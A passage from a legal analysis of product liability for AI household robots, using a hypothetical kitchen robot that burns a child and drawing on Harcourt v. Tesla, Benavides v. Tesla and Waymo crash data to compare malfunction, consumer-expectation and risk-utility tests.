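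Version B fits less well, because people could disagree about whether a robot that put a pan on a bench had failed to put it "out of the way", whereas everyone would agree that a gun that fires untouched has failed. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes malfunction cases as ones where consumers have clear and settled expectations of how a product will perform. Few people yet have settled expectations of how a robot will handle a vague request.

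### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, also a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the modern version of the malfunction rule will go wrong when courts apply it to AI. Judges may give his view weight because he is working on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to set out principles for such cases. Ramakrishnan is also working on it.

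According to Geistfeld, most lawyers assume that the drafters of section 402A had manufacturing defects in mind. The Third Restatement follows this assumption and defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and so from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. Since nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, it came to define a malfunction in the same way, which left no separate role for consumers' expectations.

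Geistfeld then contrasts physical goods with AI. A manufacturer intends an airbag to inflate when sensors register certain physical triggers. If the airbag meets that specification and the passenger is hurt anyway, it has worked as intended and has not malfunctioned. Developers, however, typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer then intends the safe outcome itself, so every harm that the measure was meant to prevent departs from that intent and is a malfunction. This makes the developer strictly liable, however well it designed the measure. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax because it penalizes companies for adding safety measures that reduce harm but cannot eliminate it.

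Scholars dispute the historical premise. George Priest, a law professor, argued in 1989 that the drafters meant section 402A to cover only manufacturing defects and left design and warnings to negligence. Green, on whose work Geistfeld builds, reexamined Priest's evidence and disagreed. Most of the early cases did involve contaminated food, which resembles a manufacturing defect, but Green replies that a rule can start from one kind of case without being confined to it. He points to Page Keeton, one of the scholars behind the reform, who in 1963 thought strict liability might suit cigarettes, whiskey and cosmetics, which harm people even when made exactly as intended. Pushaw has since defended Priest's reading. Green's evidence seems good enough to show that the drafters did not deliberately limit the rule, but he and Priest agree that the drafters did not write section 402A to decide how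 safe a design should be. The history is therefore more useful for deciding the case of the gun that fires untouched than that of the robot in version B.

The contrast with airbags is less sharp for robots than Geistfeld's examples suggest. A safety layer that caps the arm's force works like an airbag, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. Cautious behaviour trained into the model is closer to his description, but a developer can state its intent modestly, as Google DeepMind does when it declines to guarantee that its models will stop for people. A court that accepted this statement might conclude that the company intended to make collisions rarer, and a single collision would not depart from that intent. Makers of physical products also have broad goals, such as preventing cuts with a saw guard. The problem therefore arises only if courts choose to describe a developer's intent as a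 perfect result.

Geistfeld's argument that a malfunction leads to liability also depends on which rule a court uses. If the court treats the missed goal as a manufacturing defect, the company is almost automatically liable. If it uses the malfunction doctrine as Ramakrishnan describes it, the failure only allows the case to go to a jury, and the company can still win.

Whether a safety feature costs its maker money depends on what the maker would owe without it. Suppose a fleet of robots would cause ten burns a year, and a feature for detecting children would cut this to two. Each burn costs $400,000, as in the pan case. If courts found no defect in a robot without the feature but treated each failure of the feature as a malfunction, the maker would owe nothing without the feature and $800,000 a year with it, which is Geistfeld's perfection tax. If courts instead held a robot defective for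 lacking the feature, the maker would owe $4 million a year without it and $800,000 with it, so the maker would have good reason to fit it.

Misreadings raise a further difficulty. In version A, the robot failed at its main job, doing what people tell it, and no safety measure failed. Its maker surely intended it to follow plain instructions, so the misreading departs from that intent whether or not the robot has safety features, and a company could not escape this liability by leaving them out. Here the rule would be a tax on selling robots that sometimes misread people, which many would find less objectionable than a tax on safety.

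Geistfeld proposes returning to what he takes to be the original meaning of section 402A. A court would ask whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning about dangers that the maker could not remove. Consumers given such a warning do not expect perfection, so an accident alone would not prove a malfunction.

If the manual says that the robot sometimes misreads instructions, the company could argue that its customers expected misreadings. A court could reasonably find that warning inadequate, because a user who cannot tell which phrases will fail can only avoid using the robot near anything dangerous or watch it all the time. The burned child never saw the warning, but consumer expectations are those of an ordinary buyer, so under Geistfeld's remedy a warning to the owner could reduce what a visiting child's family can recover.

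Ramakrishnan would keep the idea of a malfunction but move it into negligence law. If a model clearly violated a concrete safety expectation of its user or a third party, or did something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, the injured person could go to the jury with no further evidence of carelessness. Including third parties would help the child. One reason he gives is that the people best able to explain a model often have social or financial ties to the companies that build them, so a family may struggle to find an expert witness. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also prefers ordinary negligence and product liability to a special rule of strict liability for all AI. He observes that an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as a demolition robot.

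### What the court decided in *Harcourt v. Tesla*

Geistfeld's remedy assumes that consumers have expectations for a court to apply. California has used a consumer expectations test for design defects since 1978, and its courts have found that consumers often have no such expectations. The most recent example is the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026).

In December 2018, Mallory Harcourt was more than eight months pregnant and had owned a Tesla Model X for four days. She parked in her driveway and went to change her two-and-a-half-year-old son, leaving the key fob in the car and two doors open. He climbed in. The car had no start button, and with the fob inside, a driver only had to press the brake and move a stalk on the steering column to put it in gear. The boy did both, then pressed the accelerator. The car hit his mother at six or seven miles per hour and pinned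 her against the garage wall, breaking her leg and pelvis. Her baby was born about a week later and was unharmed.

The car had an optional feature that required a four-digit code before anyone could drive. Harcourt had not read the manual and did not know about it. Another feature, which slows the car near obstacles, did come on.

By trial, Harcourt had dropped every claim except strict liability for a design defect. To prove it, she relied only on the consumer expectations test and gave up the risk-benefit test, which weighs a design's dangers against its advantages. The trial judge ended the case after hearing her evidence, saying she "may be right" that the car was defective but had picked a test that did not apply. The appeal court agreed in March 2026. In April, at the request of a law firm and an industry group, it published the opinion, so lawyers can cite it in later California cases.

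Under the test, a design is defective if the product turns out to be less safe than ordinary buyers would assume, provided that the person using it did so as the maker intended or could reasonably have foreseen. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience what minimum level of safety to expect from the product. *Harcourt* describes two such situations. One is the absence of a common safety device in a common setting, as in *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), where a sharp turn threw a bus passenger from her seat, which had no bar or pole within reach. She needed no expert witness because jurors know from experience why bus passengers need something to hold. The other is an extreme malfunction, such as a car that explodes at a stoplight or loses its steering as it leaves the dealership.

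Lower courts have gone somewhat further, though not consistently.

| Test applied | Test not applied |
|---|---|
| Airbags that failed to inflate, or inflated in a minor collision | An airbag in a minor collision, in another case |
| The placing of warning lights on a forklift | A tire whose tread separated |
| A driver's seat that collapsed backward in a crash | A car roof in a rollover |
| Asbestos products that gave off toxic fibres in normal use | A rare side effect of a drug |
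| | A coating for bathtubs |
| | Lap belts with more than two attachment points |

Harcourt's case fitted neither situation. Nothing in the car had broken down, and she could not name a common safety device it lacked. She said she was used to start buttons, but did not say she had thought of them as a safety measure. The court saw the accident as an unusual misuse and doubted that consumers have any shared assumption about how a car should guard against toddlers. It accepted that people may well expect a two-year-old to be unable to drive a car, but held that surprise is not enough to make a product defective. Almost everyone injured by a product is surprised, so that standard would make almost every product that hurt someone defective.

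### Trying the test on the pan case

In version A the family would argue that this was an extreme malfunction. The owner named a place and the robot put the pan somewhere else, as if a driver had turned the wheel left and the car had gone right. The owner was cooking with a robot that the companies sold for such work, so there was no misuse. The family could also supply what was missing in *Harcourt* by identifying a particular feature, the robot's ability to carry out a spoken instruction, and a simple expectation about it. Jurors may never have owned a robot, but they could judge that expectation from their experience of asking people to move things.

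The company would reply that a robot which sets a pan down gently in the wrong place is nothing like an exploding car, because the pan became dangerous only when a child reached it. Household robots are also new, and the California Court of Appeal doubted that assumptions about ordinary cars would apply even to a Tesla with unusual safety features. The company could add that anyone who has used a voice assistant knows that machines sometimes mishear or misunderstand, and that how often a language model should be allowed to misread instructions is a question for experts.

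The family's argument seems slightly stronger, because it relies on an expectation about the instruction rather than the technology. "Back burner" cannot mean a bench. But no court has applied the test to anything similar, and California judges have been narrowing it for thirty years. A judge could easily treat the robot as another complex product about which consumers have no fixed assumptions.

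Version B is harder for the family, whose best precedent is *Campbell*. Jurors know that a hot pan should not be left within a small child's reach, just as they know that bus passengers need something to hold. The family would argue that a kitchen robot should meet that minimum however casually its owner speaks. The company would answer that the passenger in *Campbell* could point to a missing pole, while this family would have to describe a system that detects heat, notices a child and uses both facts to interpret a vague instruction. Ordinary buyers don't know how well such a system could work.

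The company could also rely on *Harcourt*, since both accidents involve a small child in a situation that the adult had not thought through. The family's best distinction is that Harcourt's son operated the car himself, while here the robot chose the bench, but that may not be enough. In California, the claim in version B would probably fail this test. It might also fail under Geistfeld's version of the test if the manual had told owners to say exactly where to put hot things.

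The result could differ in another state because, according to Sharkey, most American courts now judge designs mainly by weighing risks against benefits. In many places, then, the family could not rely on consumer expectations alone. In California it can argue both tests in the same case, and after *Harcourt* a careful lawyer would do so even in version A. Under the risk-benefit test, the family would first have to prove that the robot's design caused the burn. The company would then have to show that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers.

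## The risk-utility test and safer alternative designs

A family that cannot rely on what consumers expect has to argue about the robot's engineering. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh the benefits of leaving it unchanged. The lawyers usually argue about one specific change, such as having the robot ask a question before it put the pan down. They dispute how many injuries the change would have prevented and how much it would have cost.

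### Two versions of the test

Most states follow something close to section 2(b) of the Third Restatement. The injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". An early draft, which New Jersey Courts quote in their model jury instructions, required a technologically feasible and practical alternative that would have reduced or prevented the plaintiff's own harm. So a change that makes robots safer on average isn't enough unless it would also have helped this child.

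Under the Restatement's official comments, a court may weigh factors including the size and likelihood of the foreseeable risks, the warnings supplied with the product, and the effect of an alternative design on cost, working life, maintenance and appearance. Consumer expectations no longer decide a case alone, but FindLaw notes that they remain an important factor.

California's version of the test comes from a construction accident. In August 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, raising lumber to the second storey of a building on sloping ground. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts listed safety features the loader lacked, including seat belts, a roll bar and outriggers (arms that reach the ground to steady the machine). The maker's experts responded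 to each point. They said a seat belt, for example, would have made the loader more dangerous because an operator sometimes has to get out quickly.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed a judgment for the manufacturer because the trial judge had told jurors to look for a product "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court then set out the consumer expectations and risk-benefit tests that California courts still apply. For the risk-benefit test, it named five factors: how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and the consumer.

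These factors are much like the Restatement's, but California puts the burden of proof on the maker once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury. The court reasoned that the feasibility and cost of alternatives are technical matters that the maker knows best. In the pan case, the family would have little evidence besides the robot, because the companies would hold the test results and the engineers' cost estimates.

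Lawyers have argued over section 2(b) since before its adoption in 1997. *Restatement Third, Torts* calls it by far the most controversial provision in the document. Bradley's *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2014), an article from an American law firm, quotes Frank Vandall's view that the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law". Clune (2024) objects that judges can use it to end cases by summary judgment, without a trial, so no jury weighs the factors. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the provision, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that most American courts already required an alternative design and that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own. Some states still weigh risk against utility without requiring a specific alternative, and a few rely on consumer expectations alone.

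### One change at a time

Read literally, the "benefits of the design" could mean the benefits of the whole robot. If 10,000 families each paid $20,000 for one, they valued the robots at $200 million or more, and a few burns a year would not outweigh that. Under this reading, almost any useful product would pass the risk-utility test, including a car without seat belts.

Courts consider a change that the maker left out, and compare the injuries it would have prevented with the expense and other drawbacks it would have added. Lawfare similarly describes the purpose of product liability as encouraging precautions that are "cost justified in terms of damages averted".

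The drawbacks of an alternative design include any new danger it creates. *Barker* discusses an earlier case about a car whose fuel tank sat in a vulnerable spot at the rear. The court had to consider both whether the maker could have moved the tank and whether moving it would have led to more people being injured in other, more common kinds of crash. A kitchen robot that stops to ask a question while holding a hot pan raises the same problem on a small scale.

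### The arithmetic of the pan case

The figures in this example are invented. An integrator has sold 10,000 household robots, which together handle hot objects 20 million times a year, or five or six times a day per robot. Misreadings injure two people a year at a cost of $400,000 each, so the yearly loss is $800,000, or 4 cents each time a robot handles a hot object.

The family proposes a spoken confirmation. Before the robot lets go of a hot object, it names the place and waits for a yes. This prevents three quarters of the injuries and saves $600,000 a year. The rest still happen because people sometimes say yes without listening. Engineering and upkeep cost $200,000 a year. Users also spend two seconds on each of 20 million answers a year, which comes to about $222,000 at $20 an hour. The total cost of about $422,000 is less than the $600,000 saved, so the robot without confirmation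 fails the test.

The family might also propose that a remote employee review every action before the robot carries it out, but the robot passes the test without this safeguard. At 50 cents an action, review would cost $10 million a year and save only $800,000, even if the reviewers caught every mistake. A robot without human review would be defective only if each review cost less than 4 cents.

The result for confirmation depends heavily on small changes in the assumptions. If each answer takes four seconds, users' time costs $444,000, the total cost rises to $644,000, and the robot without confirmation passes the test. The result changes at 3.6 seconds, so the experts could end up disputing how long a busy cook takes to answer.

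The number of robots sold matters too, because engineering costs much the same for a small fleet as for a large one. With 1,000 robots, confirmation would save $60,000 and cost $222,000. With 100,000, it would save $6 million and cost about $2.4 million. If the test were applied strictly, the same robot could be defective when sold by a large company but not when sold by a start-up, which a jury would probably find hard to accept.

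Jurors don't have to do this calculation in dollars. They hear the experts and weigh the factors as they see fit, and some will recoil from a company that weighs a child's burn against two seconds of an adult's time. Lawyers still use the arithmetic because it shows which design changes are worth proposing. By that measure, confirmation is a close call and human review is clearly not worth proposing.

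### When the injury rate is uncertain

Two injuries in one year are too few to show how dangerous the robots are. Another year might bring none or five, with no change to the robots. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the same problem with rare crashes and uses a standard statistical method, the exact Poisson interval, to show the uncertainty in its crash rates. For the invented fleet, this method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2 injuries a year for the true average.

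Confirmation saves $300,000 for each injury that the fleet would cause in a year without it. The savings exceed the cost above about 1.4 injuries a year, which is well within the range.

| True average injuries per year | Saved by confirmation | Cost of confirmation | Robot without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | $73,000 | $422,000 | Passes |
| 1.4 | $422,000 | $422,000 | Borderline |
| 2 | $600,000 | $422,000 | Fails |
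| 7.2 | $2.2 million | $422,000 | Fails |

More data would narrow the range only slowly. If the fleet averaged two injuries a year for ten years, the range would be 1.2 to 3.1, which still includes 1.4. The conclusion about human review is much more certain, because review would be worth its cost only above 25 injuries a year, far outside even the one-year range.

Civil juries decide what is more likely than not, and the best single estimate is still two injuries a year, which favours the family. But if jurors conclude that they cannot tell, the party with the burden of proof loses, which is the family under section 2(b) and the company in California.

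The robots' logs are probably better evidence than the burns themselves. They should record each time a robot sets a hot pan on something low, whether or not a child is there. There might be thousands of these near misses for every injury, enough to estimate the danger fairly closely. The companies hold the logs, so the family's lawyers would want to ask for them early.

### Which changes could a family propose?

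Confirmation works only if the question describes what the robot is about to do. If the robot just repeats the instruction ("Pan on the back burner?"), the user will say yes and the robot will still carry the pan to the bench. In a robot with a planner, the software can read out the planned step. A vision-language-action model may have no such step, so the integrator would need a separate program to predict from the arm's position where the pan will go. That program could well cost more than the invented $200,000.

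Asking the owner to confirm that the pan should go on the bench would very likely have prevented the burn in version A, because the owner would have said no. In version B, the owner wanted the pan out of the way, and someone draining pasta might well agree to the bench. The robot would also have to say that the pan is hot and the bench is low, which it could do only if it had that information.

These designs are close to what companies already sell. Google DeepMind's robot model can request human help when it is uncertain. According to Claims Journal, Agility's Digit 5, a humanoid unveiled in September 2026, gives visual and audible signals when it is about to move. Making a robot also wait for a reply would be a small further change.

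Rewriting the instruction before the model acts on it requires no attention from the user, but in published experiments the gains ranged from nothing to about a quarter, depending on the model and the task. If rewriting prevented a fifth of the burns in the invented fleet, it would save $160,000 a year, and a company could leave it out if it cost more than that. The family would also have to show that rewriting would have helped their child. Their expert could test this by running the owner's exact words through the rewriting program and checking whether the robot then went to the stove. In version B, rewriting would probably not help, because "out of the way" doesn't specify where the owner wants the pan, however it is reworded.

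A force limit would not have helped either, since the robot set the pan down gently. A forbidden zone might have helped, because the integrator could use it to stop the arm from releasing a hot object below counter height, whatever the model's output. The robot would need a heat sensor, or a cruder rule that treats anything from the stove as hot for half an hour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the sensor costs $15 for each of the 10,000 robots and the engineering costs another $100,000. The zone then costs $250,000 in its first year. If it prevents 90% of the burns, it saves $720,000, making it better value than confirmation.

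The zone also weakens the case for confirmation. Once the zone is in place, only $80,000 of yearly loss remains, and confirmation would save $60,000 of that at a cost of $422,000. A company that fits the zone can therefore leave out confirmation. Plaintiffs sometimes list everything a product lacked, as Barker did, but the value of each missing feature depends on what the product already has.

The zone also has drawbacks. The robot could not put a dish in a low oven, and a fixed height would be a nuisance for an owner who uses a wheelchair and has low counters. An adjustable height would solve this, but people could adjust it badly.

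In version C the robot came with this function, so the company can hardly deny that it was feasible. The dispute would instead be about the off switch. The family could propose a function that the owner can turn off for one task but that turns itself back on afterwards. The company would reply that the owner read a warning and turned the function off anyway for convenience.

*Harcourt* shows how much a default setting can matter. Mallory Harcourt's son could not have driven the car if its optional code had been switched on, and she testified that she would have switched it on had she known about it. An expert could have proposed a car that requires a code by default, but that argument belongs to the risk-benefit test, which she had given up. According to the California Court of Appeal, when the trial judge pressed her side to name the defective feature, they replied that risk-benefit was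 "where you get into it's missing a start button".

The bluntest design change is to restrict the robot to tasks its maker has tested. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) explains that self-driving cars are already restricted in this way. A company may allow its cars to drive only by day, only in clear weather or only off the highways, and engineers call these limits the operational design domain. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs' expert criticized Tesla's driver-assistance system partly for lacking such limits.

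The simplest restriction for a kitchen robot is a refusal to touch anything hot. That would prevent all the burns, but owners would lose help with 20 million tasks a year. The restriction costs more than it saves if owners value that help at more than 4 cents a task, as people who bought a robot to help them cook surely do. A narrower limit is more likely to pass the risk-utility test. The robot could move hot pans between the stove and the counter, where the maker has tested it, and refuse to take them anywhere else.

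Waymo's experience suggests that a partial restriction need not ruin a product. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the cars kept operating on city streets, where the company says they provide more than half a million rides a week.

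### What was possible at the time of sale

Under section 2(b), the safer alternative must have been available when the company sold the product. This gives makers the state-of-the-art defence, which is the argument that nobody could have built the safer design at the time, rather than that nobody else was selling it. In *Barker*, the maker's expert said that no competing loader of similar lifting height came with outriggers, but conceded that one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model. A rival's product is good evidence that a design was feasible, but a design that no rival sold may have been feasible too.

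The defence is weak against a spoken question or a height rule, because engineers could have built either one years ago. It is stronger against instruction rewriting, at least for a robot sold before researchers published their results in 2026. If the safer design is a robot that detects people and reacts to them, the date of sale could matter a great deal. Earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers, but Digit 5 has new sensors that detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. A company that sold a humanoid in 2025 could argue that this was not yet possible, but the argument will be much harder to make for a company that sells its first in 2027.

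Even then, Digit 5 would be imperfect evidence. The account comes from its maker, which designed the robot for factories and warehouses, and the same sensors may cost too much for a household robot priced at $4,900. Preventing collisions also addresses a different danger, since a robot that stops before it bumps into a child may still leave a hot pan where the child will find it an hour later.

*Barker* is less favourable to makers on timing because it allows jurors to judge a design "through hindsight". The court also held that a maker can be liable for a design that turns out to be unsafe even if it took reasonable precautions. Feasibility is still one of the five factors, so a Californian maker can argue that the technology did not exist, but it has to convince the jury.

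Software updates make it harder to settle the date at which a court should ask whether a safer design was available. If a family bought a robot in March, the integrator replaced its model in October, and the robot then burned their child, the family would argue that the October version caused the injury and that the court should judge it by what was possible in October. The Third Restatement was written for products that leave the factory finished, and it is unclear how courts will treat one that changes every few weeks.

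### One failure or the whole record

The argument so far depends on finding a change that would have prevented one particular accident. Some scholars think this is the wrong way to judge a system that learns. In 2017, Geistfeld proposed that courts judge self-driving cars by their overall record.

Geistfeld reasoned that one operating system drives the whole fleet (every car that runs the same software). Unlike a human driver's crash, which reflects that person's carelessness or bad luck, a crash by the system results from a way of driving that all the cars share. He therefore argued that when a fully functioning system crashes, courts should look at the fleet's performance data, whatever the circumstances of that crash. If testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, the maker would have met its duty to design the system with reasonable safety.

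The maker would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and Geistfeld suggested disclosing the car's yearly insurance premium to do this. The maker would still be liable for faulty hardware, programming errors and hacking, and for treating bystanders worse than customers. Geistfeld's 2026 article on the perfection tax, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, takes a different legal approach but raises the same concern that courts will infer a defect from a single failure.

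This was mostly theory in 2017, but Waymo's fleet now provides data to test it. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries, the reduction was 95%. Waymo compiled these figures from crash reports that federal regulators require.

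An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, found similar results. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

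The results vary by city and type of crash. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes at intersections were down by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes were down by 48%. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from past driving may not reflect how its cars perform now.

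A larger gap in Waymo's comparison with human drivers is that it covers only surface streets. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence for or against the California regulator's view that the cars were an "imminent hazard" on freeways. California banned them from freeways after three entered a construction closure on 5 November and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and to corrective changes. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

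Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a self-driving fleet must do no more harm overall than human drivers, but that this is not enough. They imagine self-driving cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by the same obvious fault, rolling through a stop sign. They expect the public to react badly to a pattern of losses that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even when total harm has fallen.

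They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a good feature hides a bad one. A car with automatic emergency braking and a mediocre computer driver may be safer than the average car on the road, even though the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Similarly, a kitchen robot with an excellent force limit might be safer overall than a human cook, even if its model kept leaving hot pans on low furniture.

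Families for Safe Streets, an American campaign group, has proposed a stricter rule to prevent a good average from hiding poor performance in some conditions, according to Streetsblog USA. Self-driving cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any single operating domain. A car that is safe in cities but more dangerous than human drivers on freeways would fail. However, a car could still pass if its maker ignored a cheap fix in a domain where the car already outperforms people.

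Suppose, in the pan case, that people who moved the same hot objects 20 million times would injure ten others a year, and the robots injure two. The robots are five times as safe, so the design would pass a test modelled on Geistfeld's proposal. But confirmation would still save $600,000 at a cost of $422,000, so the design is defective under the ordinary risk-utility test. The record shows that replacing human cooks with robots prevents injuries, but the family claims that a slightly different robot would have prevented more.

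Geistfeld's position still has some merit. After any accident, a clever expert can find a change that would have prevented it, but in a learned system a change that fixes one mistake may cause others. When Yin and Zhang rebuilt one robot model to cope with reworded instructions, it at first became less successful with the standard wording. A company that had to answer for each failure separately might end up with a robot that was worse overall.

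That argues for judging the proposed change by its effect on all of the fleet's work, which the risk-utility test already allows. If asking for confirmation prevented burns but led owners to ignore the robot's other questions, the company could prove this to the jury, which could weigh it against the burns prevented. A good overall record is useful evidence of how likely an injury is, but it seems a poor reason to excuse a company from making a change that would improve that record.

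The debate may be premature for household robots because the necessary data do not exist. Police and insurers count car crashes, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS notes that other self-driving companies do not publish theirs, which makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. No one keeps comparable counts of how often people move hot pans in family kitchens or how many children are burned as a result, so no one can yet say whether a kitchen robot is twice as safe as a human cook.

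### Why the family needs an expert

An injured person who argues about alternative designs needs a qualified witness to describe them. A federal court in New York ended *Wilson-Wolf v. Tesla* in January 2026 because the driver had no such witness.

Robyn Wilson-Wolf was driving her 2021 Tesla Model 3 through snow and ice near Yonkers in March 2022 when it hit the median, crossed the road and hit a second median. She said the touchscreen had frozen and gone black, leaving her without wipers, turn signals, alerts or a speed display. The police report attributed the crash partly to unsafe speed. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) reports that a Tesla representative reviewed the car's data and found no sign of a frozen screen. Wilson-Wolf replied that the logs do not capture every malfunction and that resets before the crash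 might have erased the evidence.

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Defeats Suit Alleging Frozen Touch Screen Caused Accident* (2026) reports that Judge Nelson Román granted Tesla summary judgment, so no jury heard the case. The plaintiff may have been right about the screen, but she relied on her own testimony alone, and Román held that questions about software, electronic interfaces and their effect on a moving car are "beyond the understanding of an ordinary juror". She offered no evidence that a safer alternative was feasible, no evidence on risk and utility, and nothing to rule out other causes such as ice.

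Her claim would probably have failed even under California's shift in the burden of proof, because the injured person must first show that the design caused the injury. She could not show that the screen had failed or that its failure had caused the crash. The family in the pan case has better evidence, since the log contains the instruction and everyone can see where the pan ended up. They would still need an expert to rule out a fumble or a faulty camera.

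An article for CLM warns that experts will struggle with trained models. An engineer can hold up a broken brake line and explain why it broke. But a model uses millions of numbers to turn an input into an output, and an expert who can trace those steps may still not be able to explain them to a jury.

This difficulty matters less for the risk-utility test than for explaining why the model failed, because the expert does not have to explain the numbers. She can run the fifty-trial test in the rebuilt kitchen twice, once with the robot as sold and once with the spoken question or the height rule added. If the pan ends up on the bench in 40 trials without the change and in 2 with it, jurors can follow the result without understanding the model.

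She would need the software version from the day of the accident and enough access to install the change, and the company controls both. A court can order a company to hand such things over before trial, but the family has to ask in time. Wilson-Wolf asked to gather more evidence while Tesla's motion was pending, and the judge refused.

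## What the self-driving car cases show

No court has yet decided who pays when a robot misreads an instruction, but several have dealt with partly or fully self-driving cars that hurt someone. The fullest record comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case in which a jury blamed a death on both a driver's carelessness and his car's software. Tesla argued that only the driver was to blame, as a robot company might argue about the owner in the pan case.

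### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a poorly lit two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. The industry classes Autopilot as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car.

Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The screen displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. About a minute later, he came to a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He had dropped his phone and was reaching down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend,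 Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake, although its collision warning and emergency brakes could operate at up to 90 mph. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes. McGee admitted that if he had been watching, he would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at his speed.

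Autopilot was supposed to lock an inattentive driver out for the rest of the drive if he ignored enough warnings. The court papers call this a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

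### What the judge decided before the trial

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, which asked Judge Beth Bloom for summary judgment. A judge deciding such a request must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side, so in her June 2025 order Bloom decided only what a reasonable jury could find. She let the claims for defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. Florida accepts both the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test for design defects.

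By the trial, the plaintiffs relied on three alleged defects. First, Autopilot worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for. The manual restricted its steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Second, Autopilot monitored drivers mainly by checking for hands on the wheel, and McGee could clear a lockout by parking for a moment. Third, it did not brake for obstacles outside its lane.

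Tesla answered that industry guidance in 2019 left it to drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system, and that the law does not require a foolproof car. It also said that its emergency brakes were meant for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that no other car would have stopped for the side of a parked one. The plaintiffs pointed to Super Cruise, a rival system from General Motors that drivers could use only on suitable roads. They also noted that in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had not responded to the recommendation. Bloom held that the plaintiffs' expert evidence was good enough for a jury.

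Tesla had a better argument on causation. McGee had told the police that nothing prevented him from stopping. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, conceded that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and Cummings knew of no specific study showing that Tesla drivers do so more often than others. Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause if each contributed substantially. Because McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision, a jury could find that Autopilot had made him complacent and that he would otherwise have been paying more attention. Causation still seems the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case, because it depends on what McGee would have done in a car without Autopilot.

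The plaintiffs suggested that a mistake in developing artificial intelligence software might be a manufacturing defect, and they asked Bloom to hold off deciding because the technology was so new. She called the argument "specious" and rejected the claim because they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The family in the pan case would face the same objection if it claimed that the misreading was a manufacturing defect. Bloom's ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives the family a reason to put most of its effort into the design claim.

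### Instructions, warnings and a manual nobody read

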